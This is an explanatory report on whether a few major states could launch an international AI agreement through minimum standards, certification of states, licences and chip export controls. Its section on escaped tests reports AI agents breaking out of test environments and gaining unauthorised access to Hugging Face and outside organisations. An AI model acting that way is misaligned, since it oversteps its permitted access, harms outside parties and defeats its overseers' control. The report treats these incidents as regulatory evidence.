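# Can a few major states start a wider international AI agreement by setting minimum regulatory standards?

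## What is the proposal, and why start with only a few states?

International AI governance is the set of agreements, standards and institutions through which states try to manage the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) across borders. Most binding rules still come from national governments and the European Union (EU), and no worldwide treaty sets safety requirements for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. One proposal for closing this gap is to start with a few powerful states rather than all states.

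Under the proposal, a few states that hold much of the world's AI chips, developers and customers (the founding group) agree on a minimum standard that every member's law must require AI developers to meet. Members may require more. They then attach benefits to compliance, for instance by trading in AI products and chips only with states that meet the standard (conditional market access). A state that stays out loses suppliers and customers. If it loses more this way than it would by regulating its own developers, it is better off joining. Each new member enlarges the market that outsiders are missing, so the remaining states have more reason to join and the agreement widens.

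Trager, Harack and ten co-authors from universities, research institutes and Microsoft set out a detailed version of the proposal in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They proposed an international body that would certify states rather than companies. Their proposal concentrates on frontier models and leaves out military AI. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that even a very partial consensus might be enough, "perhaps beginning with just a few major players".

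The idea has since moved into politics. At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to set AI rules, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei reportedly wanted the coalition to exclude China and its members to cooperate on access to frontier models and trade in chips. The companies have a commercial interest in common rules, since complying with one set costs them less than complying with many. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) still recommended accepting the offer, provided that governments and civil society help write the standards and compliance is mandatory.

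### Why national rules fall short

A trained AI model is a digital file that people can copy, steal or use over the internet from another continent. Only a handful of countries develop advanced systems and chips, but access to many models "cannot easily be contained within borders", as the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) put it. The harms can also cross borders, and Trager and colleagues give the examples of fraudulent emails written by AI, which can reach people in any country, and a biological agent designed with AI in one place and released in another. A strict law in one state makes developers there more careful but does little about a dangerous model from a state with no such law.

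Another argument is that if governments believe lax rules give their own firms an edge, each has a reason to undercut the others, and standards fall everywhere. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2024) write in *AI Regulation* that states must then choose between tolerating regulatory arbitrage, in which firms shift their activity to wherever the rules are loosest, and each defending their own rules, which fragments the market. The three authors expect this choice to push countries with similar interests towards harmonising their rules in clubs, though they also expect serious obstacles.

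It is hard to say how far such a race to the bottom has gone in AI, and Trager and colleagues present it as a danger without measuring it. They also point out that firms under strict rules would like their foreign competitors to face the same ones and may lobby for that, which would counteract the race. This incentive probably helps explain why American industry supported the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. The argument from cross-border harm is therefore the stronger of the two, because it holds even if no company moves.

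### Safety as a public good, access as a club good

Suppose ten houses stand along a river that floods. Every 1,000 euros spent on an embankment prevents 300 euros of damage at each house, or 3,000 euros in all. The households gain as a group by building it. But a household that pays 1,000 euros gets only 300 back, so each does best by letting its neighbours pay. The embankment is a *public good* because it protects every house, whoever paid for it. A household that is protected without paying is a *free rider*.

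Now suppose the neighbours who pay for the embankment also own a swimming pool, and only they get keys. A key is worth 800 euros to any household. The pool is a *club good*, meaning that members share it and can keep others out. A household that contributes 1,000 euros now receives 1,100 euros of benefit, so contributing makes sense even for someone who doesn't care about the neighbours' cellars.

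Every state would benefit from a lower risk of a global AI accident, including states that leave their developers unregulated. But states can be denied access to chips, models and markets. The proposal depends on giving that access only to states that meet the minimum standards.

Proposals for small "climate clubs" follow the same reasoning. Falkner (2015) reviewed them in *A minilateral solution for global climate change?* and observed that a club cannot reserve a stable climate for its members, so it has to offer them something else, such as finance, technology or trade. Trade was an easier case because the goal itself, lower tariffs, was a benefit that members could withhold from outsiders. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) started with 23 countries, and the World Trade Organization, which grew out of it, had 161 members by April 2015.

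AI safety lies somewhere between the two. The founders most want other states to develop AI carefully, but as with climate, the benefits can't be limited to members. Regulating AI also benefits the state that does it, however. Trager and colleagues mention continued access to foreign markets and the chance to pool scarce regulatory expertise. Regulation also protects a state's own residents, who will often be the first victims of a careless domestic developer. The benefits attached to membership may therefore not have to offset all the burdens of joining, and how much they must offset will differ from state to state.

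### Why not ask every state at once?

The obvious alternative, a treaty open to all states from the start, would be slow to negotiate. The Carnegie Endowment paper described negotiating and ratifying treaties as painstaking, and as impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term. Five years passed between the United Nations climate convention of 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol, which set the first binding targets for emissions. The world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index. At that rate, capacity would grow almost 400-fold in five years, and a safety rule drafted at the beginning would apply to a very different industry by the end.

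The other objection is that such a treaty would probably be weak. Agreements differ in *depth*, how much they change what their members do, and *breadth*, how many members they have. All ten households on the river might sign a promise to keep noise "reasonable", but perhaps only three would accept silence after ten in the evening. Similarly, when every government has to consent to a treaty, its terms weaken to whatever the least willing one will accept. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, expect this in AI, where they think allied countries can cooperate most deeply and wider groups will find less common ground. However, they prefer many overlapping forums to one founding group taking charge.

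According to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), the organization China has proposed would deliberately accept minimal common norms in order to build the widest possible coalition around access and development. That may well be the better offer for a government whose main worry is being left without AI.

A small group can bargain more easily because it has fewer interests to reconcile and fewer side deals to strike. Falkner adds that negotiators behind closed doors have less reason to posture. Supporters of small groups often cite the Copenhagen climate conference of 2009, where two weeks of talks among all parties failed to produce the intended treaty. The leaders of a few large emitters, including the United States, China and India, then met informally and agreed on a short text, the Copenhagen Accord. But Falkner points out that they managed this by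 avoiding the hardest question, which was how to divide the burden of cutting emissions. Having fewer negotiators does not help much when they want different things. LawAI's *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for new international bodies, likewise attributes the speed of clubs such as the G7 partly to how much their members already agree on.

Starting small can also serve as a fallback. Trager and colleagues recommended pursuing a small agreement and a broad one in parallel. They argued that having a small group ready to go ahead alone may make the broad agreement easier to reach, because a government hoping to block or dilute it would know that it could not stop the others.

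### Who holds what at the end of 2026

The proposal relies on the concentration of AI in a few countries. Since 2022, an estimated 72 percent of the world's AI compute (the processing power used to train and run models) has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. These figures come from an October 2026 estimate in *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held about 71 percent of all AI compute at the end of 2025.

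The chip supply is even more concentrated. The American designer Nvidia accounts for over 60 percent of total compute, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. China's main alternative is Huawei, which Epoch AI expects to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could drop to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips.

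The American lead in models is much narrower. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and Chinese developers 35, and that in March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead of its closest Chinese rival. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) put the American lead at around seven months. So China does nearly as well with far less hardware, which matters for any plan that relies on hardware for leverage.

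AI revenue is concentrated in American companies. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. Customers are spread more widely. Europe, Japan and South Korea have few of the leading developers, but Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* counts capital, semiconductor technology and market scale among the combined assets of these and similar countries. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels research centre on regulation, is more doubtful about the position of middle powers (states with economic or diplomatic weight other than the United States and China), since companies based elsewhere hold most of the private power over AI. CERRE also notes that the industry beyond frontier models is already more fragmented, and that control could disperse further if AI becomes a commodity.

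The number of states needed could therefore be very small. The United States and Taiwan could together restrict most of the supply of advanced chips. Closing the large markets to an outsider's AI products would take more governments, surely including the EU.

### Three separate claims

Arguments for the proposal tend to treat three separate claims as one. The *agreement claim* is that a few powerful states can agree on a common minimum standard. The *joining claim* is that other states will then join because membership benefits them. The *strictness claim* is that the standard will still be strict enough to reduce the risk once many states have adopted it. Falkner's cases from trade and climate show how one of these claims can be true while another is false.

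The GATT met all three conditions. The founders agreed, membership grew, and tariffs fell quickly over five rounds of negotiation in the first twenty years. The Copenhagen Accord loosely met the first two. A small group agreed, and the wider United Nations process later took up its text, but the text did not commit any country to a particular share of the work. The Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate, which the Bush administration launched as an alternative to Kyoto, met only the first. Its members agreed easily because they asked little of one another, and it closed after five years with little discernible effect on emissions.

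Some recent evidence supports the agreement claim for AI. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), published by GCSP, a Geneva centre for security policy, finds that the major powers are beginning to agree on the most catastrophic risks, despite their other disagreements. But agreeing that a risk exists is still far from agreeing on a law. Trager and colleagues do not try to prove the agreement claim, since their scheme begins only once states have reached enough consensus on minimum standards.

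Falkner most doubts the claim that outsiders will join. Outsiders under pressure can fight back instead, as the United States, China and India did when the EU planned to bring all international airlines into its carbon market. He concluded that climate clubs were unlikely to win over major emitters that did not want to cut emissions. That conclusion may be too pessimistic for AI, because no climate club ever controlled anything that its opponents needed as badly as AI developers need advanced chips.

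Founders who want both easy agreement and wide membership tend to end up with a less strict standard. They can make agreement easier by inviting only like-minded states, but then the standard may not cover some of the most capable developers. They can also attract more members by asking less of them. The coalition that Amodei described at Évian would avoid a negotiation with Beijing, but its standard would not bind the developers closest behind the American ones.

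## How would a certification scheme founded by a few states work?

Under the plan Trager and colleagues published in August 2023, the international body would write the minimum standard and certify the states that meet it. It could not fine companies or punish governments, and would rely entirely on its members' trade laws for enforcement.

### Certifying states instead of companies

The plan begins with national regulators. Trager and colleagues assumed that the leading AI states would soon license their developers and hold them liable for harm. These states' regulators would help other governments build similar agencies by lending experts and sharing technical information when it was safe to do so. They would also make national rules more alike. A group of states would then found an International AI Organization (IAIO). *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) had already proposed a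 body with that name, but as a forum for policy debate that might take on regulation later.

The IAIO would check whether a state's law contains the standard and whether its authorities can enforce it. Without the second check, a government could be certified for copying a model law without hiring anyone to enforce it.

Civil aviation already works in roughly this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results. ICAO doesn't enforce its own standards, but the American aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines from the United States if it concludes that the country's oversight falls short of them. China and the EU have related rules. A well-run airline from a badly supervised country can therefore lose its American routes, which gives it a good reason to demand better supervision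 at home.

Trager and colleagues preferred this model to an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities itself and can refer violations to the UN Security Council. They considered such referrals too politicised for AI, where regulators may need to respond quickly. They also worried that international inspectors could carry trade secrets abroad, whereas a national regulator can examine a company and pass on only what the IAIO needs. But the IAIO would then depend heavily on what national regulators tell it.

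### The three licences

Trager and colleagues sketched one possible standard, under which every certified state would require three kinds of licence.

| Licence | Who needs it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Anyone developing or deploying a model that takes more than about 10²⁴ FLOP to train | Describe the training method, data and hardware to the regulator in advance; have the risks evaluated; prevent unauthorised copying and modification |
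| AI firm | Firms that train models above a compute level the plan leaves open | Show that systems are secure; follow guidance on sharing models; document past compliance |
| Data centre | Operators with more than about 1,000 data-centre-quality chips | Turn away unlicensed firms and projects; account for every such chip bought; report customers who train frontier models or put them to high-risk uses |

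Both numbers are examples from 2023, and the authors expected the FLOP threshold to need adjusting as training methods became more efficient. According to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 20 times the threshold. The licence would therefore have covered the leading models of 2023 and some trained with far less compute.

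Licensing data centres helps enforce the licensing of developers, because a data centre that trained a model for an unlicensed developer would risk its own licence. The two thresholds also fit together, since 1,000 chips would need about 29 days to reach 10²⁴ operations if each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ a second during training, roughly what Nvidia's H100 could manage in 2023. A developer could stay below the chip threshold by training for longer, or by splitting the work among several small data centres. Trager and colleagues foresaw the splitting, and suggested that regulators also consider how close together the chips are and how fast their connections are.

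Member states could vary this system by using other legal tools that met the same standard. The proposal also calls for legislators to add penalties for developers who release models irresponsibly.

### Restricting trade in both directions

Under the import rule, a member would allow the sale of an AI product only if every state in its supply chain were certified. The rule could cover far more than chatbots. A tractor built in a certified state might fail the test if its guidance software came from an uncertified one. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods, and that governments would have to develop their trade controls further. Forestry offers a partial model, since certified wood is documented through the whole supply chain.

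Members would refuse to export chips, models and other AI inputs to uncertified states. Existing export-control groups for missile parts and dangerous chemicals have a "no undercut" policy, under which one member should not make a sale that another has refused. An AI group would need the same rule, or an uncertified state refused by one member could buy from another.

Trager and colleagues expected that states would need certification to buy advanced chips, but that certification would not guarantee access, because governments also restrict chip exports for other reasons. This weakens the offer, since a state could pass the laws, meet the standard and still be unable to buy the chips. The more often that happened, the less reason other states would have to join.

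According to the paper, the trade restrictions could survive a challenge at the World Trade Organization. Trade rules allow measures that protect safety or essential security, provided they are not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. Judges would probably weigh the importance of the goal, how much the restriction contributes to it, how much trade it blocks, and whether a milder measure would work. An internationally agreed standard would help the founders' case, but refusing to certify a state that met the standard because they disliked its government would presumably weaken it.

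Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues as evidence that trade measures work. Hoffman and colleagues found that most treaties fail to produce their intended effects, but that those enforced through trade or finance do better.

### The enforcement clause

A trade restriction also hurts the state that imposes it. If a certified state stops enforcing its licences, each of the other members would prefer to let the rest cut off trade, because its own companies lose sales if it takes part. If they all wait for one another, the state goes unpunished. Punishing rule-breakers is a public good, so members are tempted to free-ride on it, just as they are with safety.

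Trager and colleagues therefore proposed an optional clause that would, after some lead time, require a state to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it could be certified. Their co-author Harack (2024) calls this "strong" enforcement in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*. Under "basic" enforcement, each member chooses whether to restrict trade.

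Under the strong version, the restrictions take effect when a state loses its certificate, without a vote in any parliament. A government that wants to keep trading with that state must either repeal its own law, and so lose its own certification, or persuade the other members to change the standard. States usually have to act together to enforce an agreement, but here they would have to act together to avoid enforcing it. For the ten houses on the river, this would be like a pool lock that stops working for households that haven't paid, so that no neighbour has to guard the gate.

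Some shipping rules already rely on provisions of this kind in domestic law, and Trager and colleagues report that these provisions have worked well. But they expect the strong version to be harder to launch, because governments would have to give up some control over their trade before knowing whom they might have to cut off. They add that politicians could at least tell voters they were making a serious attempt to solve the problem.

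The clause could also cause the scheme to collapse. Trager and colleagues warn that a key state's exit might set off a cascade that reduced the strong version to the basic one, or ended the agreement altogether. The United States, which has most of the world's AI compute, could set off such a cascade. If it left and lost its certification, the remaining members' laws would require them to stop buying American AI. Few governments would accept the damage to their own economies. Once one suspended its law, the others would find it easier to follow, and members would soon be deciding case by case again. The clause is therefore much better at keeping small members in the agreement than large ones.

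### How one state might get in

Norland is a hypothetical country of 15 million people with no AI law. It has one ambitious AI developer, a data centre with 5,000 advanced chips, and a tractor maker that trains its own guidance software. The founding group has just certified its members, whose trade laws take effect in a year.

When the year is up, the tractor maker loses its largest foreign market. The data centre can't order the next generation of chips. The developer tries to rent computing power in a member state, but the operators there aren't allowed to serve an unlicensed firm. All three businesses ask the government to seek certification.

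Norland's parliament passes a law that creates the three licences. The data centre needs one because it has more than 1,000 chips. The developer needs one for itself and another for its next model, which will take 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The tractor maker's small model falls below the threshold, so it needs no licence. The tractor maker lost a market because Norland had no such law, even though the law requires almost nothing of the company.

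Norland has hardly anyone who can evaluate a frontier model, so it asks the IAIO to monitor the developer. Trager and colleagues included this service for states that cannot afford a capable agency of their own. The IAIO would do the technical work, and the state would keep the power to impose penalties. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) points out that a ready-made standard also saves national regulators from having to work out for themselves which rules they need. ICAO gives comparable help. After its 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States provided training there.

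In its first audit, the IAIO finds that Norland's regulator can issue warnings but cannot impose fines, so parliament amends the law. Under the strong version, Norland must also restrict AI trade with uncertified states, including a neighbour that supplies its companies with cheap models. This restriction may cost Norland more than any other condition, and it applies however carefully Norland's developer works.

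Norland then receives its certificate. The tractors can be sold again, and the data centre can apply for new chips, though approval is not guaranteed. The neighbour has lost a customer and so has a little more reason to seek certification. If Norland later cuts its regulator's budget and loses its certificate, the other members' laws will exclude it again.

The scheme works smoothly in this example because Norland has no other supplier of chips and no other large market for its tractors. If it had both, it might never have changed its law.

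### Who would found and run the organization

Norland joins late, so it accepts rules that others wrote. Trager and colleagues wanted the IAIO's board to include states with and without frontier developers, as well as representatives of technical experts and civil society. They suggested a rule like the IAEA's, which reserves board seats for whichever ten states are most advanced in nuclear technology at the time. Norland could then gain influence if its AI industry grew.

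The paper describes governing the IAIO as difficult. In nuclear power and aviation, the strongest states wanted broadly similar things from the international body. In AI their interests differ more, and some might use the IAIO to learn about their rivals' technology. The paper therefore leaves open whether the IAIO should be a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a partnership between governments and private organizations. Non-profits such as ICANN, which manages internet domain names, were founded without a treaty. Harack sees it as an advantage that the scheme doesn't require one, since each member can enforce it through domestic law.

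Trager and colleagues give the few-state start more prominence in their short summary than in their full report. In the summary, an initial set of states establishes the IAIO and works out the shared standards through it. The full report gives more space to a global summit, with the small founding group only as a parallel track. A steering group with members from both frontier and non-frontier states would manage the summit process, all UN states could contribute, and the participants would aim to settle the organization's structure within six months.

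The full report also gives a precedent for many states reaching agreement quickly. In late 1944, 52 governments negotiated the Chicago Convention, which established ICAO, in about a month. So a large group can move quickly when its members want similar things. The Financial Action Task Force, the anti-money-laundering body that was also a model for the IAIO, began with the G7 and formed about as quickly. Trager and colleagues caution that many negotiations take much longer, particularly when interests diverge, as they say interests in AI do.

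They see other advantages in a club of like-minded states, whose members would share sensitive information more readily and trust one another's judgement when they could not share it. But they expect the club to have less legitimacy with other states, making those states less likely to comply with its standards. A two-level arrangement could partly solve this problem, with one standard for everybody and stricter rules among close allies.

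### The exemption for military AI

The IAIO would cover only civilian AI, which means all AI except systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. Trager and colleagues gave three reasons for starting with civilian AI. The first was that companies were building most of the leading models. In 2022, American firms invested about 47 billion dollars in AI, while the US government invested about 3 billion. The second was that governments were already discussing rules for civilian AI, and the third was that arms control is slow and often fails.

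They did not think military AI was less dangerous. Competition between armed forces can be fiercer than competition between companies, and states that have fallen behind may have the strongest incentive to cut corners on safety. They hoped civilian rules would have some indirect effect on military AI, because military systems tend to rely on civilian technology and suppliers. They also hoped governments would gain experience they could later use in arms control.

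Exempting military projects probably makes the first agreement easier to reach, since no government has to open them to scrutiny. It also leaves a large gap, because a government could take a frontier project outside the minimum standard by placing it under its defence ministry. Governments would be most tempted to do this with the projects that other states most wanted to see regulated.

### A smaller version built on chips

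In a paper written in September 2024 and posted in July 2025, Belfield proposed a scheme that needs fewer founders. Members of this *Secure Chips Agreement* would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that doesn't comply with international safeguards. Only five governments would need to participate actively: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Companies in these places dominate the production of such chips and chipmaking equipment.

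The model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows exports of nuclear material only to states that comply with IAEA safeguards. An International AI Agency would set the equivalent safeguards for AI. It would monitor firms and data centres, and might eventually inspect them, whereas the IAIO would certify governments. Belfield regards the difference as one of degree.

The agreement would develop in four phases. Governments would first give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its owner in a registry, which could start with reports from just six companies. They would then trace chips from one holder to the next and audit suppliers at random. In the third phase, new chips would contain security features, such as a way to confirm their location. Members would withhold chips from states outside the agreement only in the fourth phase. The first three phases would also strengthen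 the existing export controls of the United States and its allies, so governments could begin without committing to the fourth.

Belfield argues that the five would have good reasons to take part. Once they had regulated their own developers, they would not want to supply a "compute haven", a state that attracts AI projects by leaving them unregulated. A state outside the scheme could not rely on stockpiled chips, because new generations soon make old ones uncompetitive.

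The proposal has problems, several of which Belfield acknowledges. It would encourage smuggling and the development of rival chip industries. States that buy many chips but have no effective AI regulation, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, might resent a system that denies some states a technology that others may have. China might see the agreement as another hostile measure. Belfield replies that the export controls of 2024 already cut China off from advanced chips, and that the agreement would at least offer a way to regain access. However, Belfield also expects the new agency to consist of American allies without China. To get chips, China would have to accept safeguards written by its rivals, and it may well prefer to make its own chips.

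This version also depends entirely on Belfield's assumption that frontier models will keep needing enormous amounts of compute. Belfield says the case would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, changed that. The agreement also would not keep a dangerous foreign model out of members' markets, which is the purpose of the IAIO's import rule.

Norland's data centre would still get no new chips, but Norland could keep selling its tractors abroad, so the tractor maker would have no reason to lobby for an AI law. A state with no plans for a large data centre would lose almost nothing by staying out.

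## What would the minimum standard require?

No government has adopted the three licences that Trager and colleagues outlined, and a founding group would more likely build on existing rules. The EU and China have binding rules, and three voluntary texts from autumn 2026 cover some of the same subjects: the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, and Britain's proposal for a "Manchester Compact".

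### The binding rules

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Their developers must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attackers. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details, and following it is the easiest way to show compliance with the Act. Signatories analyse four risks in particular: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control. They also accept deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

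The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the office can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 percent of yearly sales.

China's main binding text is the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. Before a company offers the public a service that could influence public opinion, it must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration. Technical guidance from 2024 lists 31 risks to test for, including inciting subversion, discrimination and copyright infringement. At least 90 percent of the answers to a random sample of test questions must be acceptable. Separate rules from 2025 require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. Chinese officials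 have also warned about losing control of AI, but in a framework that is only guidance.

### The voluntary texts

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that the controls work, an external auditor checks them again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

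The Accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and will aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The standards are also internal, so two companies could meet the January deadline with quite different ones. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism behind it.

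The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories of the Paris Call. The governments include France, Britain, Japan and Canada, and the companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to be able to shut their models down. They also promise to support independent testing, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". All signatories commit to comply strictly with national authorities' safety standards, though this requires little of them in countries without such standards.

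The Manchester Compact is still an aim for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four principles, and the UK's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to win signatures by acting as an "honest broker" with the EU, the United States and China.

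| | EU AI Act and code | China's rules | White House Accord | Paris Call | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Law, with an optional code | Law | Voluntary | Voluntary | Proposal |
| **Risk assessment** | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Security assessment before public launch, mainly of content | Monitor capabilities and behaviour, including cyber, biological and chemical risks | Disclose known risks; develop a common framework | Developers open about the risks |
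| **Outside testing** | Independent evaluators under the code, with exceptions | Regulators review filings and can inspect | External auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | Support independent evaluation where appropriate | Independent experts can check developers |
| **Incident reporting** | Serious incidents, to the AI Office | Illegal content and serious cybersecurity incidents, to the authorities | Internal, to a board committee | Strengthen existing channels | Quick reporting by developers |
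| **Security of model weights** | Cybersecurity for the model and its hardware | General network and data security law | No specific duty | No specific duty | Keep AI from "bad actors", without details |
| **Human control** | Loss of control is a risk to assess and reduce | No specific duty in the 2023 measures | Controls against models entering systems in unintended ways | Ability to shut down, including during training | People can see when AI goes wrong and step in |

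### Where the rules overlap

All five texts call for some risk assessment and allow for someone outside the development team to check it. But they overlap less than this suggests, because Chinese assessments look mainly for forbidden content, while European ones look mainly for catastrophic misuse and loss of control. A model could do well on one and badly on the other, so a common standard would have to specify which risks to assess.

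Only the EU explicitly requires developers to secure the model itself. This is a serious gap elsewhere, because a thief who copies a model's weights (its trained parameters) can run it without the safeguards its developer was required to maintain. The Accord also lacks a requirement to report incidents to a public authority, although California's 2025 frontier AI law imposes one on large developers. The United States therefore has some binding rules, but they come from individual states.

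The White House's voluntary framework for testing frontier models might narrow the gap if other governments could read it. The White House finalised it in August 2026 but has not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In September, a group of AI policy advocates urged Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Other states cannot write the framework into law while it remains secret, though it can still guide American companies.

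Human control is the hardest part of the standard to turn into a legal duty. The first principle of the Manchester Compact is that AI "does what we want", but the leaders of the UK's AI Security Institute told Burnham in November that no known method can consistently ensure this (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). If a law required it, either no frontier developer could comply or regulators would have to accept weak evidence of compliance.

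A standard can still require particular precautions, such as the shutdown mechanisms in the Paris Call. But even those apply only to models the developer controls, not to copies of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The Paris Call acknowledges the danger of people removing safeguards from such models but sets no rule about it.

Few of the likely founders have a national law that could be certified today, even if they agree on principles. Britain wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Trump opposes federal legislation, and Duball describes Congress as at an impasse. If each government waits for the international standard before legislating, the founding group will have no certified members.

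### Tests that escaped

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The EU's AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent them formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of reporting by Euronews. Google later disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a test.

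These incidents exposed a weakness in the AI Act, the most detailed of the five texts. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the agent hacks. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around placing things on the market, and that experts have reached no consensus about models still in testing.

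The Commission holds that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. The Act's text gives this some support, since it requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale. The Act's exclusion for research also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a test that was meant to stay in the laboratory but reached the real world by accident. The Commission appears to think that the duties apply to at least some such incidents. Soares reports that the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a report the Act required, after models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

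The Commission's reading seems stronger for companies that already sell frontier models in Europe, because it is hard to manage a model's risks over its whole life while ignoring the period before release. It is weaker for a developer that has not yet sold anything there. Formal investigations could begin in December 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*) and may settle part of this question.

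Even if the Act applies, its strongest power, withdrawing a model from the market, does little in cases where the model was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company can also say it has shut down the model and moved to another. Pandit suggested that regulators could instead restrict a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the problem.

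China's 2023 measures have a similar gap, because they do not cover organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. General cybersecurity and criminal law would still apply to a hack. The voluntary texts are clearer about this period. The Accord covers monitoring during training, and the shutdown promise in the Paris Call extends to training and internal use. A founding group could close the gap by adding one sentence that says the duties begin when training begins. Companies would probably resist, since regulators would then see unannounced projects.

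### Which models the standard would cover

A standard for frontier models needs a test for what counts as one. Most existing rules use a compute threshold, a number of operations in training above which the duties apply. Developers can estimate that number before they start, using a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to correct it. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

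The founding states could agree on every duty and still disagree about which companies have to perform them. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, while California's threshold is 10²⁶, so a model between the two would be covered in the EU but not in California. Norland's planned model, at 3 × 10²⁴, would need a licence under the scheme of Trager and colleagues but would fall below both thresholds.

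Compute is an attractive basis for a threshold because regulators can apply it before anyone knows what a model can do, and because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. But the relationship between compute and capability keeps changing. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. If that pace has continued since the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, a developer could now match a 10²⁵ FLOP model of that time with about 9 × 10²³ FLOP. The new model would fall below both the EU's threshold and the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold proposed by Trager and colleagues.

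At the same time, developers now train their largest models with far more compute than before. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the EU's threshold, which GPT-4 had been among the first to cross only two years earlier. A fixed threshold therefore covers many models that are well behind the frontier, while missing small models that would once have been at the frontier. Changing the number can't solve both problems, because raising it exempts more small, capable models and lowering it burdens more developers whose models pose little danger.

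Training compute is also an incomplete measure of a model's capability. Developers can improve a small model by training it on the outputs of a large one, or improve a finished model's answers by letting it spend longer on each one.

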